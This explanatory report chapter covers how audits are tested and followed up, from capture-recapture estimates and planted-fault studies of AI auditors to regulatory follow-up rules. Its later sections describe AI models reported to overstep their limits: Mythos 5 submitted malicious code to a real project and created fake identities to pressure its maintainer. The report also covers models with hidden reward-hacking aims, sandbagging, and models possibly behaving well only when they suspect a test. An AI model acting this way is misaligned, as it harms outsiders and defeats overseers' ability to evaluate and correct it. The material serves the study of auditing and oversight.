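Planted faults can also show whether to trust an estimate from a second inspection. Suppose two teams audit the same office separately and find 12 and 10 real faults, with 6 in common. The method used earlier on Ruth's and Ines's findings gives a total of

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so about four remain undetected. The estimated total depends heavily on the overlap. It would be 30 if the teams had found four faults in common, and 15 if they had found eight.

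This figure is too low if the teams find the same faults easy. Suppose the office really has 30 faults, of which 10 are easy to find and 20 are hard. The first team finds eight easy ones and four hard ones, and the second finds six easy ones and four hard ones. Even if each team's finds are random within each group, the teams will have about five easy faults and one hard fault in common. The formula again gives a total of 20, which implies that four faults remain unseen, when 14 do.

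The commissioner knows how many faults she planted, so she can check the formula's estimate against the true number. If she plants 30 faults and the formula gives 20 from the two teams' results, its estimate of the real faults is probably too low as well. But she can't correct that estimate by multiplying it by 1.5, because the real faults may be a different mix of easy and hard ones than the planted faults.

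### Four teams and a model with a hidden aim

Researchers have also tested audits of AI models this way. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The aim was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training, even when this made the answers worse for users.

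The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it on conversations that exploited most of these biases. The model also began to exploit the rest, which had appeared only in the documents, so it had apparently learned the general aim of exploiting reward models' biases as well as the individual habits.

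The teams did not know the aim or how the researchers had trained the model, and had three days to investigate. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim in time. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read the replies, and did not find it.

The successful teams tried unusual prompts and searched the training data, where documents about the biases of reward models were a strong clue. They also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can label and search.

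The result fits the idea that auditors need more than conversations with a model, but four teams are too few to prove it. If one team was bound to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one in four chance it would be the team with the least access. The training data was also unusually helpful because it included documents that described the fault, which a company is unlikely to have if its model develops a fault by accident.

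*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar exercise with ten planted models, some of which deliberately scored below their ability on tests. The exercise used only one team of auditors, who couldn't repeat the blind test once they had learned the answers, so it gave no detection rate. Some techniques looked promising only after the team knew which models were underperforming, which is weak evidence that they would have worked in the blind test.

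### AI auditors on planted models

An AI auditor can start each audit with no memory of the last one, so researchers can repeat the test hundreds of times. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for such tests in *AuditBench*. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. After each investigation it listed ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any was right.

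With ordinary chat alone, the auditor identified 35.5% of the planted behaviours. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% by using another AI model to write many different openings, which the audited model continued as plain text. Some tools lowered the rate. One meant to make the audited model more honest reduced it to 22.3%, partly because its answers then included false confessions that misled the auditor.

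Detection rates varied widely between behaviours. With chat alone, the auditor identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but it rarely noticed when a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. With a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, the auditor found this behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

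Auditors can fail even when they have a useful tool or good evidence. In two thirds of the audits that offered a simpler version of the text-continuation tool, the auditor never tried it. In other cases the auditor misread good evidence. For example, one set of summaries described a model that grew more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the auditor reported this as flattery.

The scoring is generous in two ways. An auditor with ten guesses can list several common faults and hope that one is right. And all 56 models had a planted behaviour, so AuditBench doesn't show how often the auditor would report a fault in a sound model. A company that wants to use such an auditor should also test it on models with nothing planted.

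#### How the planting changes the result

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in several ways. Averaged across tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations. The two groups also differed in a later stage of training, so the type of training material may not explain the whole gap. In the hardest group, no tool raised the success rate more than about two percentage points above that of ordinary chat.

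Later tools have done much better on the easier models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of about 83% to 91% on the two groups trained on documents, compared with 42% to 44% for chat alone. Its method adjusts the model's internal activity to make its answers more honest. The tool that did harm in the original tests worked in a similar way, but with a worse technique. The new results don't cover the models trained on conversations, where better tools are needed more.

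A behaviour might be easier to find simply because the model shows it more often. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by adjusting the training so that small models with the same harmless quirk showed it about equally often. The quirks included a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. Detection still varied widely with the training method. One tool, an AI model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time for one set of training methods and 16.3% for another. The ranking of the methods also changed from quirk to quirk, so no single adjustment can correct for the method.

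A medical example is closer to the decisions in this report. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) planted three biases in models that answer medical questions. The models favoured rheumatoid arthritis as a diagnosis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor investigated 163 of these models, starting from ten answers that showed the bias. It described the race bias most accurately and the age bias least. It did better when the model's written reasoning mentioned the bias, which suggests the test partly measured how openly a model explained itself. An auditor who passed a test on the race bias could still miss the age bias, so a test needs several kinds of fault.

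### Are planted faults like real ones?

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted fault may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, in which case the detection rate is weak evidence of how often auditors find faults in real audits.

Planted faults may well be easier to find than real ones. The person who plants them may leave traces, like the neat handwriting in Houston. Training a model on one narrow behaviour can also change it in other ways that tools detect, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. But planted faults can also be harder to find, because they have no victims. A real fault in a benefits office produces complaints, appeals and worried caseworkers. An auditor who sensibly starts with the complaints will find none about a fault planted last week in a copy of the files.

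Wang and colleagues tested whether more realistic models are harder to audit. They measured how closely each model with a planted fault still resembled the original, for example in its medical knowledge and the quality of its conversation. The results were mixed. Models with the race bias revealed more about it if they had kept more medical knowledge, but models with the gender bias revealed less if they had kept better conversation quality.

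*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on natural faults. The researchers looked for odd behaviour in models that nobody had tampered with, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In 26 of 30 attempts, one model misread the range of numbers that a piece of code could produce, because it was misled by the names of the code's two parameters, "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts.

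The researchers then asked an AI auditor to predict which edits would change a model's behaviour. They gave it three tools for reading the model's internal activity, all of which had helped auditors find planted behaviours in earlier tests. None improved its predictions. The tools' output often described both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never described one as causing the other.

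This is a reason not to assume that success on planted faults will carry over to unplanted ones, though the comparison isn't exact because the tasks differ. A tool could be useless for predicting the effect of an edit and still help find an unknown fault. A fairer test would give auditors the same task on planted and unplanted faults.

An organisation can test auditors with one of its own past failures. It takes a version of its software from before it fixed a serious fault, restores the records from that time and gives both to auditors who haven't heard of the case. For example, auditors could receive the original hospital program that predicted cost, with the bills and medical records, to see whether they notice that sick patients miss out on extra care. That case is famous, so a lesser-known one would work better, especially for AI auditors, whose training data may include the famous one.

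Suppose a group of auditors finds 70% of planted faults and 30% of restored real ones. The planted faults are too easy to find, so the 70% should not be used to estimate what share of real faults an audit would find. The planted faults may still be useful for comparing auditors if those who find the most planted faults also find the most real ones.

Restored failures are also a biased sample, because somebody has already found them, and faults that nobody has noticed may be harder to find. As a second check, the commissioner can keep the audit report and compare it with the faults that appeals, complaints and court rulings reveal over the next two years. The commissioner then counts how many of the faults that existed at the time of the audit appear in the report. This takes longer and also misses faults that never surface, but the auditor can't prepare for it and nobody has to invent the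 faults.

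## From audit report to correction

The last of the five steps is acting on the report. The auditor has little control over this, because the auditee owns the software, employs the staff and holds the money it may have to pay back. But she can write her report and check the response in ways that make inaction harder to hide.

### One finding, from report to refund

Suppose a ministry's software sent 60,000 repayment demands between January and June. The auditor recalculates a random 400 of them from employers' payroll records and finds that 20 are more than €50 too high. All 20 went to people who are paid every four weeks, because the software doubled their income in months with two payslips.

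Her report should start with what she examined and what she left out. She checked the amounts demanded from January to June, but not earlier demands or the firms that collect the money. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written by METR staff, is a good model. The reviewers disclose that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, that their review is "relatively lightweight" and that Anthropic could have vetoed it. They add that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

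Next, the auditor grades each finding by the harm it does. The error rate in her sample is 5%, five times the 1% threshold the ministry set before the audit, so this finding is disqualifying. She also found 80 demands without a supervisor's signature. If the signatures would not have changed any amounts, this finding is superficial and belongs at the back of the report.

A serious finding needs a deadline and an owner with the power to fix the problem. A response such as "The department will review its processes" provides neither. If a calculation error has led to overcharging, for example, the finding needs two owners, because the head of software can correct the calculation but only the finance director can refund the money.

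The ministry must also decide within days whether to stop the system. The software sends 10,000 demands a month and about 500 of them are wrong, so it would create another 1,500 wrong debts during a three-month repair. The ministry can avoid most of these by holding back every demand that involves a month with two payslips. It should also stop collecting the debts it has already demanded from people with such months. Both measures cost little, since the ministry can still collect genuine debts in the autumn. If nobody knew the cause yet, it would have to hold back all demands.

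Stopping a system is harder to justify when people depend on it. Switching off the software that pays benefits would hurt far more families than the fault does, so the ministry would have to check risky cases by hand instead. Whoever decides whether to stop the system should not have a budget that depends on the debts collected.

The programmers then correct the calculation, but they should also find out why nobody identified the fault sooner. Perhaps all the made-up claimants in their own tests were paid monthly, or caseworkers reported strange results and never got a reply. Unless the ministry fixes that problem too, the next fault may last just as long.

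The auditor tests the repaired software on fresh cases, because retesting the original 20 would show only that the programmers had fixed those. She draws 300 new cases of people paid every four weeks. If all are correct, the error rate in this group is probably below 1%. She also includes some people who are paid weekly or monthly, in case the repair has broken something else.

Now that the ministry knows the cause, it can search its whole database for people who have already received a wrong demand. It finds 3,100 wrong demands from January to June, close to the 3,000 estimated from the sample. The fault began with a software update the previous September, so the search also finds 2,000 wrong demands from before the audit period. The ministry should correct all 5,100 without waiting for complaints, because many recipients can't tell that a demand is wrong. It has to refund those who have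 paid, call off the collection firms and ask about other losses, such as interest on a loan taken out to pay the demand. It should not ask people for old payslips when employers' payroll data contain the same figures.

Finally, the ministry publishes the number of wrong demands, the number it has corrected, the amount it has refunded and anything that remains unfinished.

#### How to close the finding while the debts stand

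The ministry could stop at several points along the way and still report that it had dealt with the finding.

| What the ministry shows the auditor | Wrong debts still standing |
|---|---|
| A new paragraph on four-weekly pay in the manual, and a list of staff who attended training | 5,100, plus about 500 more each month |
| Corrected software, and letters cancelling the 20 debts in the sample | 5,080 |
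| The same, plus a clean test of 300 fresh cases | 5,080 |
| Cancellation of every wrong demand from the audit period | 2,000 |
| Cancellations and refunds for everyone affected since September | 0 |

Robodebt stopped at a point like the second row, with relief only for the people who had appealed, but without the corrected software.

How easy this is depends largely on the wording of the recommendation. The ministry can satisfy "improve guidance on four-weekly pay" with the first row, but not a recommendation to cancel and refund every demand that counted two payslips as one month's income and to report how many there were.

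A recommendation can also be wrong, or more expensive than necessary. The ministry knows its own software and may have a better repair in mind, so the auditor should specify the result and let the ministry choose the method. If the ministry rejects the specified result, a named official should explain why in writing, and the auditor should publish her reply beside the explanation.

### What the law requires after the report

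The EU's Digital Services Act has the most detailed follow-up rules of the three regimes compared here.

| | EU platform audits | Illinois AI audits | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to recommendations | Implementation report within one month, unless the audit opinion is "positive" | Cooley lists none | Internal team checks that the company has dealt with any issues |
| Who receives the audit report | European Commission and national regulator | State emergency agency and attorney general | Committee of independent directors |
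| What the public sees | Audit and implementation reports, with redactions, within three months | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | No deadline for publishing anything from the audit |
| Can the company decline a recommendation? | Yes, with reasons and any alternative measures | No rule that Cooley lists | No rule |

Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, a platform must take "due account" of the auditor's recommendations. If it declines one, it must explain why in its implementation report and describe any other steps it has taken to address the breach. X gave reasons for declining its first auditor's recommendations on systemic risk, but the act does not require anyone to judge whether such reasons are good enough. The European Commission can still open a case about the breach, but the case can take years.

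There is a case for letting platforms refuse auditors' recommendations. Auditors are interpreting duties that no court has yet clarified, so a platform that had to obey every recommendation would in effect be letting a private firm decide what the law requires of it. A simple improvement would be to require the auditor to respond publicly to each refusal within a month or two.

Platforms can also accept a recommendation without changing much. The act requires a platform to assess risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. According to Albert, the first audits of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry out such an assessment. The auditors did not say whether any particular feature should already have been assessed. A platform can therefore implement the recommendation by writing a policy,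 much as the ministry added a paragraph to the manual.

In Illinois, the developer has 30 days from receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted version, and to send the report to the state. The auditor must identify material deviations from the law and recommend improvements where appropriate. Cooley warns developers that an audit report could become a roadmap for regulators and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to consider the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. This is ordinary legal advice, but the risk it describes gives developers a reason to want vague findings. The state could weaken that incentive by treating a fault more leniently if the developer repaired it promptly and told those affected.

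The White House accord is formally called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). It had no timetable until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies have now agreed to hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. They are also to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" for a meeting of the independent board committee, by 31 January 2027.

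The auditor will therefore start up to a month before there are standards for her to check. The committee may have no audit findings to discuss at its first meeting, because the companies haven't set a date for the auditors to finish. The commitments are also still voluntary. The committee could partly make up for this by keeping a list of open findings and refusing to close any without evidence from a retest.

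None of the three regimes specifically requires a company to correct decisions that a fault has already affected. Other laws may give a claimant or user a right to correction, but she usually has to know about the fault before she can exercise that right.

### Whether findings change what people do

The best-known evidence on audits of AI products concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published an audit, *Gender Shades*, that named three companies whose products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini retested the three products in August 2018, along with products from two companies that the first audit had not covered. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women.

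| Company | Named in the first audit | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months of the first audit. The comparison suggests that naming them helped, but doesn't prove it. Amazon and Kairos weren't tested in the first audit, so we can't tell whether they improved too. The retest also used the same photographs of members of parliament. A company could have tuned its product to photographs like these without improving it as much on blurred images from a security camera, so a retest needs fresh cases.

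Most audits of AI have less effect. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed, Raji and colleagues (2024) reviewed 341 academic papers from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies. They found that only a subset of audits led to consequences such as a product recall, a redesign, a new company policy or a ban, and they call this kind of impact "fairly uncommon". The true share may be somewhat higher, because a company that quietly fixes a fault has little reason to credit the people who exposed it.

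Birhane and colleagues connect an audit's success to its design, its methods and the institutions around it. They treat communication and advocacy as a stage of the audit that follows testing. Auditors with no contract can choose their target and publish what they like, but they struggle to get data and may face retaliation. Hired auditors get better access, but their client often decides what happens to the report.

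#### Feedback to doctors and nurses

Health care has far more evidence, because researchers have run hundreds of trials in which some health professionals receive a comparison of their work with a standard and others don't. In a typical report, a doctor might read that she prescribes antibiotics for 60% of coughs, while the most careful fifth of her colleagues prescribe them for 20%. The 2025 Cochrane review of these trials, by Noah Ivers and colleagues, covers 292 studies.

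On average, feedback raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 6.2 percentage points. The median improvement was 2.7 points, and about a quarter of the results showed no improvement. Professionals whose performance was low at the start tended to improve more, as did those who also received other support, such as training or reminders.

These trials tested a fairly mild form of audit. Recipients were compared with their colleagues but did not risk losing their licences, and most presumably wanted to treat their patients well. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to what would happen if a benefits office sent its caseworkers their own error rates. They are little help in predicting whether a company would correct a fault if doing so would lose it money.

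#### Punishment in Brazil, and a perverse effect in Chile

The threat of punishment seems to matter when officials gain from the fault. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they spent federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compared municipalities that had been audited before with others facing their first audit. A lottery had chosen both groups, so they should otherwise have been alike on average.

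Corruption was 8% lower in the municipalities that had been audited before. An audit also made later legal action, such as a police raid or a conviction, about 20% more likely. Avis and colleagues estimate that fear of such non-electoral penalties explains most of the fall in corruption, and that fear of losing votes explains much less. This fits the Gujarat experiment, where the plants that risked the harshest penalties cut their pollution most.

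An 8% fall is still small, and some of it may reflect concealment. The study measured the corruption auditors found on their second visit, and officials who had been audited before may have learned where auditors look.

Audits can make conduct worse. In Chile, auditors used a longer checklist for public auctions than for contracts awarded directly, so agencies that used auctions risked more findings. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2017), in *Distortion by Audit*, found that audited agencies then held fewer auctions and awarded more contracts directly, although auctions are generally more open and competitive. An auditor who reports twelve missing dates in one procedure may therefore push an office to use a different procedure that requires less paperwork but gives claimants weaker protection.

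#### "Implemented" does not mean "effective"

Audit offices often judge their influence by the share of recommendations that auditees carry out. GAO follows up on each of its recommendations and calculates the share that agencies have implemented after four years. In recent years, that share has usually been about three quarters.

This figure is useful, and much better than relying on agencies to report their own progress. But it counts all recommendations equally, though some matter far more than others. Suppose the auditor of the repayment demands makes seven recommendations about signatures, manuals and training, and an eighth to refund money collected on incorrect debts. If the ministry carries out only the first seven, its implementation rate is 88%, but it has refunded nobody. An audit office that wants a high rate also has a reason to recommend things that agencies were going to do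 anyway.

Adopting a sensible recommendation may not change the outcome for the people affected. The Board of Veterans' Appeals adopted the written procedure that GAO recommended for its accuracy rate, but this does not help a veteran whose refusal was badly explained.

For serious findings, an audit office could publish a second figure, such as the error rate before and after the repair. For the repayment demands, that might be "5% wrong at the audit, none of 300 wrong at the retest, and 4,870 of 5,100 people refunded". This takes more work than marking a finding as resolved, so it makes sense only for problems that harm people.

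### A safety test that reached real people

The later steps can be hard even when everyone involved wants to correct the fault, as a recent failure in a test of AI models shows. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour of the alert, they stopped every run and isolated the machines involved.

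AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs, models took a total of 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

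#### Two organisations with something to fix

AISI listed faults in its own test. It had deliberately given the models open internet access so they could download tools, and had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models became more capable. The test had no real-time monitoring. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible to complete within its limits. But the faulty instructions can't be the whole explanation, because the model also overstepped in some runs where its instructions were correct.

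AISI promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and checks that every task is solvable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in these tests. It reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, and that the usual cyber safeguards were switched off.

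Better containment protects outsiders during tests, but it doesn't explain why the model attacked them. During the incident, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated "persona". To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for AISI in a simulation with no internet access, as reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They took the model's summary of its own work from just before it submitted the malicious code, then inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

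With all 16 added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in each of 25 runs. But when the researchers separately asked it about the same situation, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs. It often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file.

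The replay makes an innocent mistake a less likely explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish its task. They had no access to the training records, however, and call their evidence for this indirect.

#### A retest that the newer models may have recognised

The researchers then wrote 100 new simulated scenarios for a retest and measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

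| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The low rates for Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 make them look almost completely repaired, but these models may behave better only when they suspect a test. They considered that they might be in a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. The ministry's retest would have the same flaw if its staff could tell which 300 files the auditor would read.

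Anthropic and AISI lean towards different explanations. According to XenoSpectrum's comparison of their reports, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out awareness of the test. Anthropic's explanation has some support from its work on separate incidents, in which it found that biased reasoning had decreased across its models over time, though it did not find a single root cause. Both explanations could be partly right, and the published figures can't distinguish between them.

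The opposite problem arises when a model believes its surroundings are fake. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning invented results, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack in reality. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting bad behaviour in such runs as important evidence, because Mythos 5 also described its target as simulated when it attacked a real person.

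#### Looking for earlier cases

Both organisations also searched old records, the equivalent of the ministry looking for wrong demands from before the audit period. AISI rechecked past tests totalling nearly four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Anthropic's search concerned a different set of incidents, in which an outside partner's misconfigured test had connected Anthropic's models to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff discovered a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for an AI model to review, and the review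 found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

The first search went wrong because it covered an incomplete list of records. Preparing the files for an outsider exposed the gap before the outsider had read them. The wider search is much more reassuring, although one of Anthropic's own models did the second stage and may overlook the same problems as the models it was checking.

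In the July case, AISI was investigating a test it had designed, and Anthropic was investigating a model it had built. They published their reports on the same day and disagreed in places, which is a good sign, but neither organization is independent of what it examined, so AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for a separate review. To determine why the newer models attack less, METR would probably also need Anthropic's training records and a retest that the models can't distinguish from ordinary work.
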